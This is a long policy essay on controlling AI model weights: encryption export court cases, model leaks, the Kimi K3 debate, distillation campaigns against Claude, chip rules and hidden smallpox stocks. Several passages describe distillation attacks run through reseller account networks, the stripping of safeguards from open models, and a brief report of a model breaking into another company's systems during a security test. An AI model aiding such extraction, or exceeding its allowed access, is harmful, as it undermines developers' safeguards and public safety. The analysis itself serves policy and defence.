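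The short-lived weights rule of January 2025 made no such exception for AI and did not cover open-weight models. A developer that needed a licence to send its best model to one foreign customer could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights, much as under China's draft rules. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes the problem as well known but effectively unsolvable, partly because of free-speech law. The Trump administration has not tried to close the gap either. Its voluntary review of new models, completed in August 2026, leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

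### Karn's book and disk

Three Americans challenged the encryption rules in court during the 1990s. Phil Karn, a network engineer, had the narrowest case. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that contains source code for several strong ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that it did not control the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition.

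Karn sued in 1995 and lost the following March. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that the First Amendment protected the code. He accepted that officials were restricting it to keep foreign intelligence targets from hiding their communications, not because they objected to any idea in it. Judges call such a restriction content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, a fairly lenient test that requires the restriction to serve an important government interest without limiting speech much more than necessary.

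Karn argued that the restriction was useless because foreigners could already get the same ciphers from the book or the Internet. Richey refused to consider this, saying that foreign policy was the President's business. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

In 1997 an appeals court sent the case back because the Commerce Department had taken over the export rules. Commerce also refused to lift the export controls on the disk. *The Applied Cryptography Case* (Karn, 1999) reported that a new judge agreed in February 1999 to hear evidence. But the relaxed rules of January 2000 let Karn export the disk, and he allowed the court to dismiss the case as moot. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that he had got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes", although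 it was less satisfying than winning.

### Bernstein and the right to publish source code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had designed an encryption method called Snuffle that was built around a hash function. Hash functions turn data into a short fingerprint that people can use to check for errors. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, a distinction Bernstein thought absurd. Snuffle's source code took up less than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added the hash function.

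The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper about it, or instructions in English. It exempted the paper only after he sued in February 1995.

Bernstein won in the trial court, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code, unlike an equation, can make a computer do something. The majority did not think this removed the source code's protection as speech, especially since computers would soon respond to spoken commands.

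They objected mainly to how the licensing system worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. There was no deadline for a decision once an application reached the President, and no court could review a refusal. The Supreme Court had set stricter standards for film censors in 1965, including a short time limit and prompt review by a judge. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would cause the direct and immediate harm that might have justified a prior restraint.

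The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who receive encryption code want to encrypt messages, not discuss the code. He considered exporting it closer to supplying a tool than to speaking.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling on 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court.

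In October 2002 a government lawyer told the trial judge that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules. He said, for instance, that they did not want an e-mail every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that the judge relied on these assurances and dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein could return to court if the government threatened to enforce the rules against him.

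### Junger and the limits of the victory

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence to export any electronic version that contained the controlled code.

Junger lost in the trial court but won on appeal in April 2000, when the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. They thought courts should consider what the code does later, when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction. The government would then have to show that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it.

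The judges did not decide whether national security justified the encryption rules. They sent the case back so that the trial court could consider the relaxed rules, and Junger dropped the case. Junger (2001), in *Bunner wins DeCSS trade secret appeal*, explained that he had won on appeal and would have faced "an unhappy District Court Judge" if he had continued.

Of the three cases, only Junger left a binding appeals-court ruling on free speech, and it binds federal trial courts in only four states. The encryption cases are often said to have established that code is speech, which is fair for source code, but Junger's judges also accepted that the government can regulate such speech for good enough reasons. No surviving appeals-court ruling decides whether officials may require a licence before someone posts encryption code online.

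The government changed the rules, probably in part because it feared losing in court, so the plaintiffs still got most of what they wanted. By then, Zimmermann's PGP had been circulating abroad for more than eight years.

### DeCSS: an order that could not recall the program

In late 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released the DVD-unlocking program DeCSS. Eric Corley posted it on the website of *2600*, the hacker magazine he published. Eight film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on such tools. In January 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to take the program down. Corley did so but linked to other sites that had it, and after a trial Kaplan banned the links as well.

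A federal appeals court in New York upheld the ban in November 2001, in *Universal v. Corley*. The judges accepted that programs can be speech, even as object code. But DeCSS also let people unlock a DVD without understanding how the program worked, and Congress had aimed the law at that function. The judges therefore treated the ban as content-neutral and found that it passed intermediate scrutiny.

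Hundreds of other websites had posted DeCSS. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts, turned it into a poem and encoded it in a very large prime number. Kaplan had compared its spread to a disease that keeps passing from person to person after the original source is gone. He did not think this excused Corley, since a court can stop one person from adding to a harm that others are also causing.

In a related California case, the organisation that licensed DVD encryption sued Andrew Bunner and others who had posted DeCSS, accusing them of revealing a trade secret. In 2004 a state appeals court lifted an order against Bunner because so many people had already published the program that the organisation had probably lost any secret. The studios' claim against Corley did not depend on secrecy, so they could still win after the program had spread.

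The New York ruling is more useful than the encryption cases to a government that wants to restrict publication. Congress had written a specific ban and a judge applied it after a trial, whereas the encryption rules let officials decide case by case. The ruling was a clear legal victory, but it stopped only one publisher.

### The export licence for a bird flu paper

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, adapted the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets and submitted a paper on the work to *Science*, an American journal. An American advisory board recommended leaving out the methods, then changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing a revised version.

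European export rules covered technology related to the virus, so the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send the manuscript to the United States. He at first planned to send it without one but eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus then went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. The European rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but in September 2013 a Dutch district court held that neither exemption applied. It read the exemptions narrowly because the rules were meant to stop the spread of weapons. The court thought Fouchier's work went beyond basic research because it had a practical aim, and the manuscript contained information that was not yet public.

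That reading protects a paper only after publication, whereas the American guidance also protected it while it was being submitted to a journal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had done similar work and published it in *Nature*, a British journal. Under the American guidance, he could have sent such a paper to London without a licence, but a scientist in Rotterdam needed one to send it to Washington.

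In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set aside the district court's ruling without deciding who was right. Fouchier had received his licence and published the paper, so the judges found that Erasmus no longer had a legal interest in the answer. The district court's ruling had been the only judgment on the question, so the appeal left none in force.

The appeal would have left much unsettled in any case. A Dutch ruling would not have bound other European countries, which issue their own export licences. The government had also granted the licence, so no court had to decide whether the government could suppress the paper. A refusal would have raised a much harder question about freedom of expression.

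### Are model weights speech?

Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that "it is unclear whether AI model weights are speech." The encryption cases support arguments on both sides. Researchers publish weights so that others can test their results and study how a model works, which resembles the scientific exchange in Bernstein's case. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech because of how developers make them and what they are made of. On this view, the government would have to pass the strictest test before restricting them.

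A second argument is based on the model's answers. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, including an AI model. He also compares developers to editors, because they choose a model's training data, aims and safeguards. If he is right, a ban on publishing weights would restrict both the developer's choices and the public's access to the model's answers.

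The opposing argument is that people don't read weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. A cryptographer could follow Snuffle's four pages, but a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, printed at 3,000 numbers a page, would fill more than 900 million pages, and no expert could learn the model's behaviour by reading them. That length also makes it impractical to publish weights as a book, the way PGP's supporters published its code.

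Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, so a law can restrict their transfer because of the dangerous things they make possible. Researchers can extract information from weights, though only with software, but this does not make the weights speech, just as studying a strand of DNA with instruments does not make the DNA speech.

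The claim that a model's answers are speech is also disputed. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues that the answers do not communicate the thoughts of the model's developer or user, because a model can produce ideas that neither of them had or endorsed. But it accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to tools that help people speak. On that view, the government would still need a reason to restrict a model that people use for writing.

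The functional argument seems stronger for the weights file itself, but choosing between the two views may matter less than it appears, because the judges in Corley's case accepted that DeCSS was speech and upheld the ban anyway. A law that restricted weights because a model could help someone break into computers would probably face the same intermediate test. Courts would be much more likely to strike down a law that restricted a model because of the political opinions in its output.

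The government's evidence would then be crucial. The judges in Junger's case wanted proof that a restriction would reduce a real harm, which would be hard to provide if people could already download an equally capable model. Richey refused to consider almost the same objection in Karn's case. The outcome could therefore depend on whether a court is willing to question officials about national security. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

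### Building free-speech safeguards into a licence

Vagle proposes that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The ruling in Bernstein's case suggests what these might be. The law would state what makes a model too dangerous to publish, and officials would have to decide by a fixed date. A developer could quickly challenge a refusal in court, where the government might have to prove its case. A confidential letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would not meet these standards.

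These safeguards make sense for a government that wants a licensing system to last. Without them, the system could fail as the encryption rules did in the Ninth Circuit if courts decide that weights are speech, however dangerous the model. If courts decide otherwise, the safeguards will have taken some time and effort. Clear criteria and deadlines would also help developers plan releases without guessing what officials might object to.

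The safeguards are harder to apply to weights than to films. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time, and the government may not finish by the deadline. Judges may also need to see secret evidence about what an enemy could do with the model. When the government is late or its case is uncertain, free-speech law generally allows publication, because wrongly silencing someone is a serious harm. But wrongly allowing a release is the harder mistake to fix, because nobody can undo it, while a judge can reverse a wrongful refusal a month later.

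## What can be enforced after weights are public or imitated?

Meta and the French company Mistral each had a language model leak, and neither regained control of it. Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Meta gave the files to researchers who applied and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other, so there was no central server that Meta could get shut down.

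After the weights of its LLaMA models leaked, Meta sent takedown notices to Hugging Face and GitHub. The sites removed some copies of the weights, and GitHub disabled a program that downloaded them. Websites usually comply with such notices because doing so protects them from liability, so Meta did not have to prove that copyright covers weights. Copies kept circulating on BitTorrent. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop.

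Meta kept approving researchers after the leak. Two US senators wrote to the company in June to criticise the release and ask how it had assessed the risks. In July Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and use it commercially on certain conditions. The leak may have made that decision easier, but it was probably not the only reason, because Meta had published the weights of other research models before.

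Mistral hardly tried to get its leaked model back. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model named Miqu on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described the model as old, and the leaked copy was compressed. Mensch suggested in a comment on the Hugging Face page that the poster might credit Mistral, but he did not demand the model's removal.

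### Kimi K3 and the restrictions officials considered

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and deliberately published its weights on 27 July, according to Sharma (2026) in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that Moonshot also published tools for running it efficiently, and that Alibaba's cloud business and a computing platform with Huawei chips could already run it. Foreign users would therefore still have had other hosts if the United States had banned hosting K3.

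US officials had been discussing Chinese models since at least 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several measures they considered, most of which would have put pressure on the companies that make or host the models.

| Measure | Intended effect | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exports to the named Chinese companies need a licence | A panel of agencies had approved additions by June 2026, but the administration held them back |
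| Executive order on hosting | US companies may host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Under consideration in September 2026 |
| Security advisory | US companies avoid Chinese models | Considered in 2025 |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce Department restricts Chinese AI as a risk to domestic supply chains | Draft circulated in summer 2025 |
| Financial sanctions | Chinese developers lose access to American business | "On the table", according to the Treasury Secretary, in summer 2026 |
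| Pentagon purchasing | The military removes DeepSeek's models within 30 days | Congress enacted it in December 2025 |

To avoid friction with Beijing, the administration delayed adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). After K3's announcement, Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* said that some listings seemed certain. But in August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the government was still negotiating over Chinese models. No general ban on using them seems to have followed by early December.

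A listing would also have restricted K3 less than the debate implied. The Entity List restricts what people may send to a company, such as chips and software. It does not itself forbid Americans from downloading something the company has already published, although many businesses would probably avoid a listed supplier.

Sharma doubts that a true download ban would be lawful, and points out that every restriction Congress has passed works through the government's own purchasing. She compares the weights with the Huawei equipment that Congress decided to remove from rural American phone networks. Nobody has a list of the computers that hold a copy of K3, but the government knew who had the Huawei equipment and paid them to replace it. Even so, Congress first provided $1.9 billion, the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was unfinished after six years.

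### Ban, leave alone or test first

The proposals alarmed much of the American technology industry. An open letter of 24 July, published in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. More than 230 companies and organisations signed, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Google and OpenAI joined a little later, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

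The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued against a ban because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, outsiders can find flaws in an open model that they could not find in a closed one, and relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Many signatories have a commercial stake in open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, and several others earn money by hosting open ones.

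Anthropic also opposed a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that stopping American businesses from using open weights would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. It also would not address his main worry, that an authoritarian government could use powerful AI for military superiority or repression. Such a government could train the most dangerous model in secret and never publish it.

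Amodei disagreed with the signatories about whether openness favours defenders. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly make a weapon from materials that are easy to buy, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle the question for each model with evidence. Anthropic sells only hosted access and would gain from tighter rules on open weights, but compulsory testing would cover its own models too.

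*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes a fuller case for reviewing models before release. MacCarthy objects that the government's voluntary review leaves out open models and attributes the gap partly to the industry's campaign. Meta planned to publish the weights of a new version of its Muse Spark model. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from tests that the closed version would face, especially since the closed version had got into another company's systems during a security test.

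Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, sometimes in minutes. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. Critics conclude that testing open models is pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them. A better reply may be that reviewers can remove the safeguards first and measure what the model can do without them, since a criminal would use that version.

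A review matters only if models that fail it are kept off the market. MacCarthy argues that the government can do this through websites such as Hugging Face and large cloud companies, where most people would get or run a model. This would deter ordinary businesses, much as it does with pirated films. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly proposes making access to the American market conditional on passing safety tests. But Alibaba runs a site like Hugging Face in China, and MacCarthy accepts that companies and servers abroad are the real enforcement problem, which he looks to cooperation with China to solve. These measures are more useful before a developer publishes its weights, when it can still keep them private if the model fails. Once the weights are public, the platforms can remove only their own copies.

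### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping weights closed does not prevent imitation. A developer with only hosted access can distil a model by asking it many thousands of questions and training another model on the answers. The copy may perform much worse than the original in areas the questions did not cover.

Imitating a model can be cheap for a narrow purpose. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 example instructions and answers for less than $500, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them for less than $100. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions much as OpenAI's model did, but it was much less capable overall.

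Developers also routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences. Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic later accused Alibaba.

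| Disclosure by Anthropic | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the three companies together |
| | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | |
| | MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Five campaigns | Nearly 200 million, of which 151 million by Alibaba | Not given |

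Tom's Hardware reported the June figures from a letter to two senators, and the September figures come from Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The totals may overlap, so adding them could double-count.

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China. The companies got access through resellers that control large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller opened another. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which is not suspicious for a busy programmer. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for near-identical requests across hundreds of accounts, along with shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

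The companies asked Claude for the kinds of output that are most useful in training. DeepSeek asked it to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek's own model worked examples to learn from. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and is trained to favor the ones that score well. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

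Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights, but they don't help against distillation, because it uses the answers that the developer sells to customers. If each of the 16 million answers was 2,000 tokens long, they would total about 128 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the size of the Kimi K3 file.

Anthropic says it attributed each February campaign with high confidence, in some cases because account data matched particular employees. Outsiders can't check most of this. The gain from distillation is also difficult to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill of the company doing it, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* accepts even though it argues for strong penalties. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to train K3. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against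 blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) notes there was no evidence that K3 had learned from Mythos, Anthropic's most restricted model. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American leaders but cannot put them ahead.

### What the defences achieved

In February Anthropic was building software to detect distillation, sharing evidence with other developers and cloud companies, and checking more carefully who opened educational, research and start-up accounts. It also planned to make its answers less useful for training. By October it was restricting access to Claude's reasoning, the working the model writes before its final answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers were collecting about 90 to 99% less data. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce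 AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, gives the same range as 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning.

Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so a distiller that found a new way to avoid detection would make the defences look better than they are. A rival that gets less data may also still learn just as much. A company that had been collecting ten times more than it needed could lose 90% with little effect, and it would still have everything it collected earlier.

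The defences have drawbacks for legitimate users. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests trigger a false alarm, but that Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even though the customer gets no answer. At 0.1%, a service with ten million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them. Researchers and programmers who want to see how Claude reached an answer also lose information, even when their requests are not blocked.

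### Penalties for distillation

Export controls do not cover unauthorized large-scale distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Fortune*. Kratsios condemned the practice in an April memo, but the memo created no penalty. In it, he warned that distillers could deliberately remove security protections, according to ASIS International.

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, urged Congress in 2025 to make it a crime to distil a model in intentional breach of its terms of service. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that legislation would take too long and that the president should instead use existing powers in steps. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which requires only reasonable cause based on specific facts. The president would then declare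 a national emergency and forbid American cloud providers to rent the three companies computing power for training. Officials could also sanction individual researchers and the resellers who supply the accounts used for distillation. If the three companies continued distilling, the government would cut them off from the dollar economy entirely.

The steps are meant to give the companies a reason to stop, so each would come with conditions for lifting it. Lifting them requires knowing whether the companies have stopped, and only the American developers, who compete with them, can see the traffic. Companies previously put on the Entity List set up new subsidiaries within weeks. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earth metals, for which the United States has few other sources. Prosecutors might charge people with stealing trade secrets, but it is unsettled whether a model's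 answers count as secrets, and suspects in China would be hard to bring to trial.

The signatories of the July letter accepted that unlawful extraction needs a targeted legal response, but warned against restricting distillation in general. American developers are also in an awkward position because they trained their own models on material from the Internet, often without asking.

### Chips in other countries

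A distiller still has to train its own model, so it needs chips. Chinese companies could legally rent advanced American chips in other countries until 19 November 2026, when an American rule restricting this took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using rented computing to get around the limits on shipping chips.

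The rule applies to the chips, so it does not depend on the disputed idea that using a computer remotely is an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or certain other countries. The requirement also applies if the data centre's owner later switches the chips to such customers. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters now also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned operations. The rule also formally removed 4E091, the unused control on model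 weights.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals the performance of about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

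That is far too few to train a leading model, for which companies use tens of thousands of chips, but plenty to run one. The K3 file would fill the memory of 20 H100s, and a company might use 32 to leave some working space. A data centre just under the threshold could therefore run more than 20 copies of K3 for a Chinese customer without a licence. The rule limits training new models much more than running existing ones.

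A Chinese company might try to stay under the threshold by renting from many small data centres. The rule adds together sites that are networked to work as a unit, and a company would have to network them that way to train one large model. Serving customers doesn't need those connections, so that work would be easier to split up. Companies may also use Chinese chips or smuggled American ones, or conceal who the final customer is, which matters because the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows.

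### Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that American companies' defences against distillation had slowed Chinese AI development and that the new computing rule threatened further delays (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). According to the story, Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, partly because of better defences against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the computing rule could delay its release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad.

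The sources are anonymous, and some of these statements are better supported than others. Two people told Reuters that Z.ai missed its date, and the lack of a release in November is consistent with that. Only one of them blamed the defences, and only in part. Large training projects often run late for technical reasons, and someone close to a company might prefer to blame the Americans. Chinese developers have a reason to exaggerate the rule's effects if they want it relaxed, or to play them down if they are worried about their investors. Z.ai did not respond to Reuters.

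Anthropic's October figures fit the account, but Anthropic also wants people to believe that its defences work and that chip controls matter. The Moonshot figure is a worst-case forecast. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it said matched models three or four times as large. If so, the delay to the larger model may have mattered little to its customers.

Losing distillation data and rented chips probably hurts these companies, because they have gone to some trouble to obtain both. The evidence does not yet show by how many months either control has delayed them. Release dates over the next year should be more informative, especially if Moonshot takes longer than its usual six months between releases after the 90 days for existing data centres run out.

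### Models that fit on a laptop

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, where many users depend on a few suppliers. Advanced chips and large cloud companies are both chokepoints. The argument is convincing for a model the size of K3 because few people own a cluster that could run it, so most depend on a company that a government can identify and regulate.

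The argument is much weaker for small models. At four bits per parameter, K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, but Miqu, with 70 billion parameters, needs about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a powerful desktop computer. The smallest LLaMA model needs about 3.5 gigabytes, so an ordinary laptop could run it offline even if a government controlled every advanced chip and every cloud company.

Small models are less capable than large ones of the same generation, but they improve. If the memory needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that needs 1.4 terabytes today could be matched in five years by one that needs about 44 gigabytes. Controls on hardware would then delay the use of such models on home computers by five years, which could be enough time to prepare for some dangers.

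Publishing a large model can shorten that delay. Anyone with enough chips can distil K3 into a smaller model on their own machines, where no hosting company can notice the pattern of questions or ban the account. The smaller model might be good at only one thing, such as breaking into computers, but someone who wants it for that does not need it to do anything else.

Sharma identifies a different kind of dependence, on the next release. People who have downloaded K3 can keep it forever, but they need Moonshot to supply its successor, and China's government could stop companies from publishing new weights. That would seriously affect a business that wants to keep up with competitors, but would have little effect on a criminal whose current model is already good enough.

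Once a small model is dangerous enough, the remaining controls have to target the other things its user needs. A DNA supplier can refuse an order no matter which model helped design it, and a software company can fix a flaw before someone uses a model to exploit it. Email fraud requires little more than the model and a list of addresses, so there are fewer places to intervene.

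## Can anyone find hidden copies or trace a leaked one?

An inspector with a list can check that every declared copy is where it should be, but this doesn't show whether undeclared copies exist. To rule those out, the inspector would have to search everywhere someone could keep a vial or a disk drive, which is almost anywhere.

The value of finding nothing therefore depends on where the inspector looked. If there is a chance h that a hidden copy exists, and the search would find it with probability d, then after an unsuccessful search the chance that one exists is

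h(1 − d) / (1 − hd)

Suppose h, the chance that a hidden copy exists, is 20%. If a search that would find nine hidden copies out of ten finds nothing, h falls to about 2%. A search of only the declared sites has hardly any chance of finding a copy hidden elsewhere, so h stays near 20% however careful the inspector is.

### The Soviet smallpox weapon

WHO's inspections of the two official smallpox stocks cover only declared sites. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, the inspectors' mandate is to check that storage and research are safe and secure. WHO reports that the team that visited Atlanta in 2026 assessed the building, the staff's competence, the emergency plans and the security. This helps prevent the virus from escaping from Atlanta, but it can't show whether anyone has the virus elsewhere.

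WHO teams began visiting smallpox laboratories with a safety checklist in 1978 and approved the rebuilt Moscow laboratory in 1983, according to *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of WHO's official history. WHO then listed one holder of the virus in the Soviet Union, but the Soviet military also had its own. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a military virology institute near Zagorsk and lists smallpox among the diseases the programme had weaponised by the early 1970s. Tucker writes that Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who defected in 1992, told the CIA that the country had stockpiled several tons of the virus.

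The tonnage depends heavily on Alibek's word, but there is other evidence that the programme existed. Zilinskas also drew on interviews with other scientists who had worked in it, and President Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty banning biological weapons.

WHO had little chance of noticing a hidden Soviet stockpile of smallpox. The Soviet Union was one of the main donors to WHO's reserve of smallpox vaccine. Between 1980 and 1986 WHO recorded 131 rumours of smallpox worldwide, all false alarms. That was good evidence that nobody was catching the disease, but it couldn't rule out a well-contained stockpile, which would make nobody ill.

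One possible warning had come in 1971, when smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea. The Soviet military tested biological weapons on an island in that sea. Zilinskas, who dates the outbreak to 1972, says virus from a test blew onto a research ship and infected a scientist on board. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* leaves open the possibility that the first patient caught it from someone on shore. The Soviet government did not report the outbreak to WHO, and it became widely known abroad only in 2002.

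After Alibek's defection, the CIA found circumstantial evidence that several other countries might also have undeclared stocks. Tucker argued that settling the question would require short-notice inspections anywhere in the world, with no right of refusal. He thought neither Russia nor the United States was likely to agree to them. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that Russia's military biological institutes were still closed to outsiders.

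### Six vials in a cold room

Copies can stay hidden without anyone conspiring to hide them. On 1 July 2014 a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing out a shared cold room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, because his laboratory was moving. In a back corner he found 12 cardboard boxes that did not belong to him. They held 327 glass vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. Some of the virus was still live, according to ContagionLive's *Is the U.S. a Pandora's box of laboratory biosafety failures?*.

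The labels on the vials dated from between 1946 and 1964, according to a review by the FDA (2016). The building dates from 1968, so someone must have moved the vials into it, but the FDA could not establish who had made them or how they got there. The laboratories had passed from one agency to another in 1972. Several groups shared the cold room, and nobody was responsible for everything in it. The FDA had not made a complete inventory when WHO gathered the world's smallpox stocks in two places, or when the select agent rules required holders to register.

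The United States had one of the two official stocks of smallpox virus and some of the world's strictest rules on pathogens, but it still had undeclared vials of the virus for more than 30 years. After the discovery, FDA staff took about five hours to tell the official responsible for select agents and did not follow the CDC's guidelines for packing and moving the vials. The boxes were in a registered laboratory by that evening, and the CDC destroyed the six smallpox vials the following February while WHO officials watched. The FDA then searched all its storage areas, including those where it did not expect to find anything dangerous.

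A vial's label may not match its contents. In 2021 a worker cleaning out a freezer in Pennsylvania found vials marked "Smallpox", but tests showed they contained vaccinia, the much milder virus used in the vaccine (Medical Xpress, 2021).

### What a chip can prove

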